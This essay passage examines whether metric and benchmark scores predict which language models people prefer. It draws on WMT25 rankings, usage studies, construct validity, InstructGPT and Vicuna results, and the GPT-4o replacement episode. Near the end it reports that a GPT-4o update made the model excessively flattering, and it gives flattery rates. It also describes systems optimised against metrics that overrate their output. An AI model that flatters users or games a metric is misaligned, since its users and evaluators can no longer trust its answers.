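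Optimising harder against a metric can make outputs worse, because it may find kinds of output that the metric badly overrates. Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI showed this early on in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They had a model write many summaries of a text, kept the one with the best ROUGE score, and asked people to judge it. Quality soon peaked as they chose from more candidates. When they chose with a reward model trained on human comparisons instead, quality rose higher and kept improving for longer. But even with the reward model, people liked the results less when the researchers trained a system hard against it.

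The 2025 translation contest shows the effect on a ranking. Kocmi and colleagues warned that their automatic ranking could favour systems that re-rank their own candidates, and said that human ratings would replace it. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first automatically in 15 of the 16 language pairs that people later rated. In Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, it comes first among the machine systems in only one of those 15, English to Korean. Its median place is fourth. Its makers had trained it on scores from a larger version of XCOMET and from GEMBA run on another language model, and the organisers suggest this as a likely reason for the drop. (It was still a very good system for its size, and the best small open one in ten pairs.)

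English to Japanese had some of the largest moves. The places below count only the 18 machine systems that people rated.

| System | Automatic place | Human place |
|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1 | 7 |
| In2x | 2 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 1 |
| KIKIS | 6 | 14 |
| Algharb | 7 | 2 |
| Mistral Medium | 10 | 3 |

Some of this movement is noise. The raters' scores for the same Japanese translations correlated at only 0.28, and the organisers' significance tests put Shy-hunyuan-MT anywhere from seventh to eleventh and In2x anywhere from eighth to fifteenth. Even so, In2x's fall from second to eighth or below is large. Re-ranking doesn't always lead to a fall. In2x and Algharb both used minimum Bayes risk decoding, but In2x dropped ten places while Algharb climbed five.

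A cleaner comparison is between Command A, a general-purpose model from Cohere, and CommandA-WMT, a contest entry built on it with further training and minimum Bayes risk decoding. People rated both in seven of the language pairs where the automatic ranking used learned metrics. The contest version had the better automatic score in all seven, and people preferred it in five. In English to Czech, for example, its human rating was 82.6, against 76.4 for the original. The automatic scores did not reflect the declines in the other two pairs, where the human rating fell from 86.8 to 85.6 in Czech to German and from 74.0 to 34.6 in Egyptian Arabic.

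### What the scores are still good for

The 2025 results make it hard to maintain as a general rule that learned metrics are far better than word overlap, at least for COMET-22 and MetricX-25. Until recently, most of the evidence supported the defenders of learned metrics. *Preliminary WMT24 Ranking of General MT Systems and LLMs* (2024) left out BLEU and chrF because earlier studies had repeatedly found that these metrics agreed poorly with human judgments and were most misleading when comparing different types of systems.

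Learned metrics still have one advantage by design, because they depend less on the quality of the reference. In the 2025 contest, human translations reached the top group in only six of the 15 language pairs that had them. Lavie and colleagues found that BLEU's agreement with people was 0.151 lower in pairs where the reference ranked low than in pairs where it was clearly the best translation. COMET-22's agreement was only 0.043 lower.

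Any of these metrics can also be useful when the difference between two systems is large. Lavie and colleagues calculated how big the gap in scores must be for there to be an 80% chance that human ratings also differ significantly. The gap is 3.0 points for BLEU and 0.017 for COMET-22. Gaps of only 0.87 and 0.0041 are usually enough to pass the metric's own significance test. A researcher can therefore report a "significant" improvement in BLEU or COMET that is only about a quarter of the size needed for human ratings to reliably confirm it.

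Metrics can also make a small number of human ratings go further. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, estimate the difference between two systems by combining a few segments that people have rated with many that only a metric has scored:

difference = λ × (average metric gap on the unrated segments) + average of (human gap − λ × metric gap) on the rated ones

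The second term corrects for the metric's bias, and λ sets how much weight the metric gets. With λ at 0, the formula uses only human ratings. When there are many unrated segments, the share of human ratings saved is about the square of the correlation between the human gaps and the metric gaps, so a correlation of 0.5 saves about a quarter of the ratings. A negative correlation also saves some, because λ can be negative.

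They tried this on six sets of WMT ratings from 2022 to 2024. When they used GEMBA scores alone, intervals that should have contained the true difference 95% of the time did so only about 30% of the time. Adding some human ratings raised coverage to about 95%, and the intervals were narrower than with human ratings alone. MetricX narrowed them considerably more than BLEU did. These results suggest that a learned metric is worth using as long as it is combined with some human ratings.

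### Marking errors and choosing a favourite

All of these tests compare metrics with raters who mark errors. Readers asked which translation they would rather read might choose differently. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) found that some automatic metrics agreed with professional translators' error marks better than crowd workers did. Carelessness among the crowd workers may partly explain this. But if ordinary readers and translators also value different things, a metric that agrees more with translators could agree less with readers.

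Even trained people find it hard to agree on errors. Almaghout and colleagues compared the errors that two people marked in the same translation in the 2025 data, and the character-level overlap had an F1 score of 0.43. The overlap between a language model and a person was only 0.16 to 0.18 for all four models tested, which were older or smaller than the best models of 2026. The models did better at giving overall scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the raters significantly better than the raters agreed with one another in 8 of 44 combinations of language pair and text type, and significantly worse in 20. Both people and models were less consistent on minor errors than on major ones, and minor errors account for most of the difference between the best translation systems.

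Counting errors can also miss what makes a translation good to read. Fiction got the highest ratings of any kind of text in the 2025 contest, which surprised Kocmi and colleagues. One explanation they offer is that a translation can be free of errors and still lose the author's voice. They also had one researcher with translation experience mark both errors and exceptionally natural passages in 40 Serbian documents. The natural passages made up 5.7% of GemTrans's words, the most of any system, and about 4.2% of the human translator's. GemTrans placed only in the middle of the official ranking because it also made many grammatical mistakes. Claude 4 ranked well above it but had almost no exceptionally natural passages. This is one person's view of a small sample, but a metric trained to predict error-based scores would have learned to rank Claude 4 above GemTrans even if Serbian readers preferred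 GemTrans's translations.

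## Fixed-answer tests and what people ask models to do

A fixed-answer test avoids the main weakness of ROUGE and BLEU because wording doesn't matter as long as the answer is right. But it can include only questions whose answers a program can check. Premise 3 is that such questions cover a small part of what people use models for.

### From an answer to a score

Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, give an example question from MMLU. Which of these numbers does not round to 500, to the nearest hundred: (A) 458, (B) 463, (C) 547 or (D) 559? The answer is D, because 559 rounds to 600. A tester often shows the model five solved examples first and requires it to answer with a single letter. A program then compares the letter with the answer key.

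HumanEval, which OpenAI published in 2021, has 164 programming problems. One gives the model the first line of a Python function called has_close_elements and a description of its job, which is to report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. For the list 1.0, 2.8, 3.0, 4.0, 5.0, 2.0 and a threshold of 0.3, it should return True, because 2.8 and 3.0 are 0.2 apart. The model writes the rest of the function, which passes only if its output is correct on every test input.

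Models write different code on different tries, so testers report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. If they collect n attempts and c of them pass, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If 3 attempts out of 10 pass, pass@1 is 0.30 and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 0.92. The benchmark score is the average over all the problems.

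Nothing else in the reply, including its tone and length, affects the score. A model gets full marks for D even if its reason is that 559 is the largest number. A patient explanation for a child who is stuck on rounding earns no marks, and under the single-letter rule it may count as a failure to answer. The function passes even if its code is unreadable. Users often add instructions such as "keep it to two sentences" or "don't use jargon", which these questions don't include. The tests also stop after one reply, so they don't measure how a model responds when the user writes back "I still don't get it".

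Ignoring all this does have a benefit, because a model can't raise its score by flattering the examiner or padding its answer.

### What people use the models for

The early evidence for premise 3 comes from prompts that customers typed into OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out its models. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors sort the prompts by purpose. Generating text (45.6%) and brainstorming (11.2%) together made up about 57%. Classification and question answering, which are easy to score automatically, made up about 18%. Even that may overstate the share a program could score, since two thirds of it was open questions, which may not have one right answer.

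The researchers also trained two versions of GPT-3, one on FLAN and one on T0, which are public collections that turn existing language-processing tasks into instructions. Each version learned from about a million examples. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time.

InstructGPT was trained on human rankings and FLAN and T0 were not, so a fairer comparison is with the version of GPT-3 that had only learned to imitate contractors' answers, from about 13,000 prompts. FLAN won 29.8% of its comparisons with that model, and T0 won 26.8%. For these customers' requests, training on 13,000 examples like their own worked better than training on a million from public tasks. Training on the public tasks carried over poorly to customers' requests, but scores on those tasks could still have predicted which models customers would like, because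 the comparison tested training data and not the predictive value of scores.

The Playground was a tool for developers, and the public now uses these models for other things. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify messages from about 1.1 million conversations on ChatGPT's consumer plans, sent between May 2024 and June 2025. By the end of that period, about 29% of messages sought practical guidance, such as tutoring or a workout plan, while writing and seeking information each made up 24%. About two thirds of the writing requests asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise rework text the user supplied. Over the whole period, only 4.2% of messages were about computer programming and 3% about mathematical calculation, although many of the best-known tests are about code or maths.

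Some of the other 93% of messages also have right answers. Messages seeking information grew from 14% to 24% of the total in a year, and a good part of them must ask questions of fact. Adding programming and calculation gives a little over 30%, which is a rough upper limit on the share that a program could mark. Correctness matters in many of the remaining messages too. About 10% of all messages ask for tutoring or teaching, where a kind explanation doesn't make up for getting the rounding question wrong.

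The mix also depends on the product. In its June 2026 *Economic Index* report, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations with its model Claude by what Claude produced. Explanations were the most common output, at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. Code and other technical work made up about a sixth. These figures leave out Claude Code, Anthropic's separate product for programmers. The Decoder reported that, under an earlier classification, coding made up 35% of use on Claude.ai in February 2026. A coding test therefore covers a much larger share of what users want from Claude than from ChatGPT.

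Many of these conversations are long. The median Claude chat that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth. Even benchmarks built from real requests mostly leave out long conversations. *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (2026) reports that more than 70% of the items in WildBench, a benchmark of difficult requests from real users, have only one turn.

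### Matching requests to benchmarks

Some researchers have tried to measure the gap directly by comparing what people ask for with what benchmarks test. Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, started from a survey of Danish workers and checked their categories against more than four million Claude prompts. They sorted the hundred most common tasks, which make up just over half of those prompts, into six kinds of help, and a task could belong to several.

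| Kind of help | Share of use among the top 100 tasks | Tests that Miller and Tang found |
|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance | 65.1% | HumanEval, SWE-bench and others |
| Reviewing work | 58.9% | None in wide use |
| Generating text or ideas | 25.5% | WritingBench, Arena's creative writing votes |
| Finding information | 16.6% | MMLU, SimpleQA and others |
| Summarizing | 16.6% | FACTS Grounding, MRCR |
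| Structuring data | 4.0% | None in wide use |

The gap for reviewing work looks very large partly because of how the two authors drew their categories. One of their examples of reviewing work is correcting errors in existing software. SWE-bench tests whether a model can do this with reported bugs in real programs, but the authors classified it as technical assistance. Their other examples, such as checking an email for tone, seem to have had no standard test.

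*LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) found a similar mismatch within one subject. It reports that climate change benchmarks concentrate on science and looking up facts, while people who ask models about the subject want broader knowledge they can apply, presented as structured explanations.

Counting the work activities that benchmarks cover can understate the gap between tests and what people ask models to do, because a benchmark can count towards an activity without testing whether a model can do it. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) assigns 452 public benchmarks to the 41 general work activities in O*NET, a US government database of occupations. The benchmarks cover 24 of the 41, and the other 17 are physical or managerial. But MMLU counts as covering "Assisting and Caring for Others", presumably because it includes medical questions.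 "Developing Objectives and Strategies" has two benchmarks, one of which is the bar exam.

### Construct validity

Psychologists have long used the term "construct validity" for how well a test score supports claims about the quality the test is named for. Intelligence and helpfulness are constructs, meaning that nobody can measure them directly as they can height, so a test has to use tasks that stand in for them.

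Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, with 29 experts doing the reading. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Some 81% scored at least some answers by exact match with a key, while 13% used any human ratings. Most papers defined the quality they meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to. (These figures are approximate. When two people reviewed the same paper, they agreed only moderately, and the review excluded tests that companies had released without peer review.)

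The reviewers' example is GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. They judge it a generally valid test of school maths, but are more doubtful of broader claims, such as that it tests "logical reasoning". The details of the questions can also limit what a score shows. AIME, an American maths competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with, and a good score doesn't show that a model can handle awkward ones.

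MMLU can be a good test of academic knowledge and a bad test of whether people will like a model's help. In that case, anyone who uses it to predict what people will like is misusing it.

Bean and colleagues also distinguish two properties that arguments about benchmarks often confuse. A test has content validity if its tasks represent all the important parts of the quality being measured, and predictive validity if its scores predict later performance. The usage studies show that fixed-answer tests have poor content validity as measures of a general assistant, which is all that premise 3 claims. Whether scores track preferences is a question of predictive validity, which a test can have without content validity.

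### The same questions in conversation

ChatBench partly tests whether a model's benchmark score predicts how well people do when they use it, because it keeps the benchmark questions and changes only the setting. Chang and colleagues took 396 MMLU questions on maths, physics and moral scenarios and measured how often two models, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, answered correctly alone. Then they gave the questions to people recruited online, who had to chat with one of the models before answering and were paid ten cents for each correct answer. Participants were not told how to use the chatbot. The main analysis included 650 participants.

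A model's accuracy when it answered by itself was a poor guide to how accurate people were with its help. When the model could answer only with a letter, the two differed by 21 percentage points on average across subjects and models. When it could answer freely and a second model identified the option it had chosen, the difference fell to 10 points, so about half of the original difference came from the answer format.

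The gap between the models changed even more. GPT-4o was 25 points more accurate than Llama when the models answered freely on their own. When people used the chatbots, its lead was 9 points if they went straight to the chatbot and 5 points if they first tried the question themselves.

This happened because people rarely type in a question as the benchmark words it. Participants started with a near-exact version of the question, got an answer and submitted it in only 34% of conversations. Others asked something related but vaguer, such as by leaving out a number that a maths problem needed. The researchers looked at questions that GPT-4o got right in all 50 solo attempts but that a participant using it got wrong. GPT-4o had given the right answer in only 36% of those conversations, no clear answer in 43%, and a wrong answer in the rest. People also caught some of the models' mistakes, and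 did so more often with Llama, which made more of them.

GPT-4o was still ahead on average, so the solo test identified the better model but greatly exaggerated its lead. The size of that lead matters to someone deciding whether the larger model is worth its price. However, ChatBench measures accuracy, not preference. Its participants also worked on questions they hadn't chosen, and people with a problem of their own might explain it better or check the answer more carefully.

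Even with no user involved, a model's test scores can differ between its API, which programmers and most testers use, and its chat website. In spring 2026, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical test questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both for *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. Accuracy was 3.4 points higher through the API on average. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 when both ran through the API. The companies don't reveal exactly which model version answers on their websites, so some of the gap may come from comparing slightly different models.

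### How a narrow test could still predict preferences

The best reply to premise 3 is that, even if everything the usage studies found is correct, a fixed-answer test may measure abilities that open-ended work also needs, just as the spelling test identifies the better secretary. For example, a model that fails economics questions will probably make mistakes in a report on interest rates.

The idea has a standard mathematical form, the latent factor model, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies to benchmarks. Suppose that a model's test score and its popularity both depend partly on a general ability F that nobody observes directly:

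test score = a × F + e₁

popularity = b × F + e₂

Here e₁ and e₂ are everything else that affects score and popularity, and are independent of F and of each other. If F, score and popularity each have a variance of 1, the correlation between score and popularity is a × b. With illustrative values of a = 0.9 and b = 0.8, the correlation is 0.72, even if the test contains no open-ended tasks.

Under the same equations, a test predicts preferences less well among models that are closer in ability. If the variance of F falls to a tenth of what it was and the rest stays unchanged, the correlation falls to about 0.21, because most of the remaining differences between models come from e₁ and e₂. A test could therefore predict preferences well across all models and badly among the best few. Training that only makes replies clearer or friendlier, as in premise 4, would change only e₂.

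We can't assume that the factor is strong. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) argues that a high score means little unless there is reason to think it predicts performance on related real-world tasks, and that there is rarely such a reason. The first claim seems right. The second is empirical, and we can check it for preferences because people have voted on hundreds of models.

### Saturation and leaked questions

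Besides poor coverage, two common complaints about fixed-answer tests are saturation and faulty questions. A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. Miller and Tang cite an error rate of 6.49% for MMLU's questions overall and 57% for those on virology. Most leading models were already scoring close to 90% at the time. If a perfect model lost the marks for every faulty question, it would score about 93.5%, so errors in the test accounted for most of the apparent room for improvement.

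The other complaint is that test questions leak into training data. Bean and colleagues note that models do significantly worse on newly written problems similar to GSM8K's, which probably means that leakage has raised scores on the originals. They also describe a subtler problem that can occur without leakage. When a field spends years trying to improve on one benchmark, researchers keep the methods that happen to suit it, and scores rise faster than the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

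A new set of harder, secret questions would fix both faults for a while. It would still not include the letter to the landlord.

### Tests built from professional work

Developers have responded to saturation partly by moving to longer and more realistic tasks. Lambert wrote in an October 2026 post, *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, that the field has a much clearer method for raising scores than for creating meaningful benchmarks for the most advanced models.

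Many of the newer tests are for agents, models that carry out a task over many steps in a web browser or other software. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, used a language model to match tasks from 43 agent benchmarks to US occupations. The tasks were overwhelmingly in computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US jobs. Management accounted for 1.4% of the benchmark examples and legal work for 0.3%, although 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital. The researchers suspect that benchmark designers favour tasks that are easy to state and verify. Most of these tests also keep the old method of scoring. *JobBench* (2026) describes interactive agent benchmarks as scoring whether the agent reaches a target state, which a program can still check.

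In OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, models produce finished pieces of professional work, and experts from the occupation compare each one with a human professional's version without knowing which is which. GDPval's public set has only 220 tasks, but Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that it covered 47.8% of work domains and 58.5% of skills. None of the 43 benchmarks covered more of either, though GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, covered the same share of domains.

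GDPval narrows the gap between tests and what people ask models to do at work, especially since documents and reports are what people most often ask Claude for there. It has experts choose between two reports instead of using an answer key. Those choices are human preferences, so GDPval's success supports the view that fixed answers can't capture this kind of work. However, the person who needed the report might have chosen differently from the expert.

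Tests like GDPval also leave out most of what the public does with these models. *JobBench* criticizes GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, which grades complete freelance projects, for selecting tasks mainly for their economic value. In June 2025, 73% of messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans were unrelated to paid work, according to Chatterji and colleagues. Of the Claude conversations that produced guidance, recipes or creative writing, Anthropic classed more than 80% as personal.

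## When preferences change and test scores do not

Premise 4 is that training can change which model people prefer without changing its test scores, or the reverse. In the Federal Reserve example, Vicuna-13B answered the follow-up about daily life well, but the base model LLaMA-13B failed it. LLaMA had already made a mistake on the multiple-choice question. The prompt asked for only the answer, and LLaMA replied with a whole sentence that named no option.

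MMLU scores usually don't show this weakness because the prompt includes five solved questions. Each one ends in a letter, so the obvious continuation after the next question is another letter. These examples help LLaMA in roughly the way chat training helped Vicuna, but someone asking about daily life doesn't supply them.

### Ten models on two benchmarks

Zheng and colleagues supported their example with the scores below. The MT-Bench column gives the average mark out of 10 for replies to 80 mostly open-ended requests, each with a follow-up. GPT-4 gave these marks, so they are only an estimate of what people would like. Alpaca is another model built on LLaMA. A token is a word or part of one.

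| Model | Fine-tuning text (tokens) | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | none | 35.2 | 2.74 |
| LLaMA-13B | none | 47.0 | 2.61 |
| Alpaca-7B | 4.4 million | 40.1 | 4.54 |
| Alpaca-13B | 4.4 million | 48.1 | 4.53 |
| Vicuna-7B, 3,000 conversations | 4.8 million | 37.3 | 5.95 |
| Vicuna-7B, first turns only | 184 million | 44.1 | 6.04 |
| Vicuna-7B, full set | 370 million | 47.1 | 6.00 |
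| Vicuna-13B, full set | 370 million | 52.1 | 6.39 |
| GPT-3.5 | not given | 70.0 | 7.94 |
| GPT-4 | not given | 86.4 | 8.99 |

Training LLaMA-7B on 3,000 conversations to produce a Vicuna-7B model raised its MMLU score by only 2.1 points but more than doubled its MT-Bench score. LLaMA-13B, which differs from this Vicuna in both size and training, beats it by almost ten points on MMLU but gets less than half its score on MT-Bench. However, the researchers had picked conversations in which GPT-4 wrote the replies, and GPT-4 then graded the model that had learned to imitate them. Zheng and colleagues themselves describe the result as a style "preferred by GPT-4 (or approximately human)".

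The rest of the table fits less well with the paper's claim that MMLU can't effectively tell chat-trained models from base models. Training on the full set of conversations raised LLaMA-7B's MMLU score by nearly 12 points. On TruthfulQA, a fixed-answer test built around common misconceptions, every Vicuna scored higher (0.30 to 0.35) than either LLaMA (0.22 and 0.26). So chat training does raise MMLU scores when there is enough of it, and even the small set raised scores on TruthfulQA.

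The three versions of Vicuna-7B are better evidence for the other half of premise 4. The version trained on the most data scored almost ten points higher on MMLU than the version trained on the least, but the MT-Bench score stayed at about 6.

MMLU and MT-Bench put 35 of the 45 pairs of models in the same order. Of the ten disagreements, four involve LLaMA-13B, and two rest on MT-Bench gaps of less than 0.05. In the other four, a Vicuna-7B scores higher on MT-Bench than an Alpaca with a higher MMLU score. These four are more interesting because both models had been trained to follow instructions. One possible reason is the length of the replies they learned from, which averaged 65 tokens for Alpaca and 343 in the 3,000 conversations. The three strongest models in the table (Vicuna-13B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) come in the same order on both benchmarks.

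### What InstructGPT gained and lost

Ouyang and colleagues had people judge the models, so their evidence doesn't depend on test scores. Their contractors preferred even the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), to GPT-3 with 175 billion. A second group of contractors, who had supplied none of the training data, had much the same preferences. The results also changed little on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3 rather than for InstructGPT.

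People preferred the small InstructGPT to the large GPT-3, even though it scored lower on all eight public tests of language skills that the researchers ran with solved examples in the prompt.

Preference training also lowered some scores, a drop the researchers call an "alignment tax". The table shows five of the eight tests. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most sensible continuation of a passage, and in RTE it judges whether one statement follows from another. SQuADv2 and DROP contain questions about a paragraph, and DROP's questions often require counting or comparing.

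| Test | GPT-3, 175B | Preference training alone, 175B | InstructGPT, 175B | InstructGPT, 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 | 55.9 |
| RTE | 61.4 | 71.1 | 76.5 | 54.5 |
| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 | 58.3 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 | 23.9 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 | 27.7 |

InstructGPT did better than the version in the second column because the researchers mixed some of GPT-3's original training text back in. During reinforcement learning, they adjusted the model to raise the average of

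r(x, y) − β × log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + γ × log π(z)

Here r is the reward model's score for reply y to prompt x, π is the probability the model assigns to a text, and π₀ is that probability before reinforcement learning. The β term penalizes the model for drifting from π₀. The last term rewards the model for predicting z, a sample of GPT-3's original training text. Its weight, γ, is 0 in training on preferences alone and was 27.8 for InstructGPT.

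A simpler approach is to raise β, which keeps the model closer to where it started. When the researchers tried this on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the lost test scores did not recover even at 100 times the usual β, and scores from the reward model fell sharply.

Mixing in the old text did not reverse all the losses. InstructGPT still scored about 2 points below GPT-3 on DROP and 3 below on translation. The losses were larger when the prompt contained no solved examples. InstructGPT then scored 15.2 against GPT-3's 27.5 on DROP, 59.9 against 64.3 on SQuADv2, and 34.3 against 38.9 on translation.

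Some of this may be due to format. DROP scores a reply by its word overlap with a short target such as "25 to 44", so the reply "The second largest group was 25 to 44" would get about 0.55 out of 1 because of its extra words. But format can't explain everything, since preference training alone lowered the SQuADv2 score by 18 points even when the prompt included solved examples in the expected format.

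The contractors liked the model trained on preferences alone about as much as the one with pretraining text mixed in, although the two were 18 points apart on SQuADv2 and 10 apart on translation. Both models had completed preference training, so this example of scores changing while preferences stayed about the same doesn't depend on a comparison with a base model.

### What a comparison with a base model can prove

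Most of the examples above, however, involve a base model, and base models were not built for chat. When someone types a request into GPT-3, the model may fail because it can't do the task or because it can't recognize the text as a request.

Ouyang and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much of the preference gap comes from the second problem. Two of them each spent an hour looking for an opening text, with worked examples, that would make GPT-3 behave as though it were following instructions. When the best text was added before every prompt, the largest InstructGPT's win rate over GPT-3 of the same size fell from 85% to 71%. By the rating formula, its lead fell from about 300 points to about 155, so the added text closed roughly half the gap without further training.

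These comparisons show that fixed-answer tests can miss the effect of a large step in training. In 2022 and 2023, when developers were deciding whether that step was worth the effort, a developer who looked only at MMLU might have skipped it.

Finished assistants have all had chat training. In the previous section's equations, this training adds a large amount to e₂, the part of popularity that has nothing to do with the test. If it adds the same amount to every assistant, the correlation between scores and popularity among those assistants doesn't change. Test scores can therefore rank base models badly and still rank finished products correctly. The argument applies to finished products only if chat training helps some of them much more than others, in ways that tests don't measure.

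### Models that copied ChatGPT

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) studied models that had much of ChatGPT's manner but much less of its knowledge. They trained GPT-2 and LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT's replies, using about 50,000 shared conversations and some smaller collections. Around 70 crowd workers then compared the imitation models with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written which reply. The workers judged about 70% of the best imitation model's replies to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

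The copies did no better on tests than their base models, and sometimes did worse. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20 before this training and 15 after, while ChatGPT scored 31.

The copies had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained copy 81% of the time. A second reply from ChatGPT used a list in only 83% of those cases, so the copy could hardly have done better. The share of replies in an authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, the researchers asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another. Both models gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct and the copy's was completely wrong.

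In both studies, training made people (or GPT-4) like a model far more while its test scores barely moved. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the tests failed to measure something valuable, whereas Gudibande and colleagues concluded that the raters were missing errors. Someone has to check a given model's replies to determine which conclusion is right for that model, because votes and scores aren't enough. Both could be right about Vicuna, which Gudibande and colleagues list among the imitation models. Its answer about the Federal Reserve was more useful than LLaMA's, but it also had mortgage rates moving in the wrong direction.

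The 70% figure includes ties, so ChatGPT may still have won more often than it lost. The researchers also left out coding prompts, which crowd workers couldn't reliably judge, although coding is one of the areas where a gap in ability would have been easiest to see.

The two studies also differ on MMLU. Zheng and colleagues found that scores rose as they trained LLaMA on more conversations, while Gudibande and colleagues, who used the same base model and conversations from the same website, found no gain. Gudibande and colleagues made one pass through at most 150 million tokens, whereas Zheng and colleagues made three passes through 370 million and used a learning rate a hundred times lower. The learning rate sets how far each example shifts the model, and a high one can overwrite what the model has already learned. Whether chat training leaves test scores flat therefore depends on how it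 is done.

Test scores also depend on the training examples. When researchers trained the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT on 6,000 short factual questions written to resemble Natural Questions, its score on that benchmark rose from 20 to 27. There is little reason to expect the same training to help the model write a letter.

Ratings and test scores did rise together as the base model grew from 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, which is what a defender of the tests would expect.

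### The return of GPT-4o

All of these models are long obsolete. In a more recent case, hundreds of thousands of ordinary users had strong opinions about two products, though the case is harder to interpret than it looks.

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reported that GPT-5 outperformed earlier models on benchmarks, scoring 94.6% on the AIME maths competition, and that its replies were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error. The software developer and blogger Willison (2025) noted that the older models disappeared from a user's account as soon as GPT-5 arrived, without notice.

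Many users were furious. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* describes people complaining of disrupted routines and cancelling their subscriptions in protest. Within a day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers, and by 12 August all paying users could select it again. Altman conceded that OpenAI had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's traits.

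Users complained when a higher-scoring model replaced a lower-scoring one, and they wanted the old one back. But several things other than answer quality could have caused the complaints.

One was a fault at launch. In ChatGPT, GPT-5 uses a router to send each request to either a fast model or a slower one that reasons at length. In a post that Willison (2025) reproduces, Altman said that the router had been down for part of the first day and that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result. *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) treats the router as central to the backlash.

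The router also makes it unclear which scores to compare. OpenAI ran its launch benchmarks at high reasoning effort, but its system card, *GPT-5*, lists the fast model, gpt-5-main, as GPT-4o's successor. GPT-4o users would often have been moved to a model that the launch scores don't measure.

Some users had also grown attached to GPT-4o. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post, with 10,000 upvotes, that credited the model with helping its writer through anxiety and depression. Altman wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology, in a post quoted by Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's Sam Altman brings back GPT-4o and boosts GPT-5 limits*. Habit also played a part. OpenAI (2026) later said some paying users had wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to the new model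 and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

A blind test can separate the style of the answers from attachment and habit, because evaluators don't know which model they are reading. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations to AI developers, funded its own blind test. In it, 490 evaluators held 850 conversations with the chat versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5, on subjects such as sensitive life advice, venting and small talk. The evaluators preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, and the rest were ties.

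Surge AI calls this a clear preference for GPT-4o, but that overstates the result. Excluding ties, GPT-4o won 52.7% of the time, a lead of about 19 rating points. If people liked the two models equally, a gap at least that large would turn up by chance in about one in eight such tests. VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o* describes a public site that offered the same blind choice, and the results visitors posted were also split.

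Surge AI left out science and advanced reasoning, where GPT-5's advantage on tests was greatest. The rough tie between the two models therefore applies to the kind of conversation GPT-4o's defenders cared about most, and GPT-5 would probably have done better on a wider mix of requests. The result is decent evidence that GPT-5's higher scores brought little or no benefit in personal conversations, but poor evidence that people in general preferred the lower-scoring model. It also can't rule out that GPT-4o was better to talk to over months of use, since the evaluators spent less than an hour on each conversation.

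OpenAI also deliberately gave up some of GPT-4o's appeal. After an update earlier that year made GPT-4o excessively flattering, the company trained GPT-5 to flatter less, acknowledging at launch that this can reduce user satisfaction. Surge AI's evaluators found some flattery in 9% of GPT-4o's replies and 2% of GPT-5's.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, this time with two weeks' notice. Business customers could still use it in their custom assistants until 3 April. Some users campaigned against the decision under the tag #keep4o, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models* reports. The company said it removed the model because only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day.

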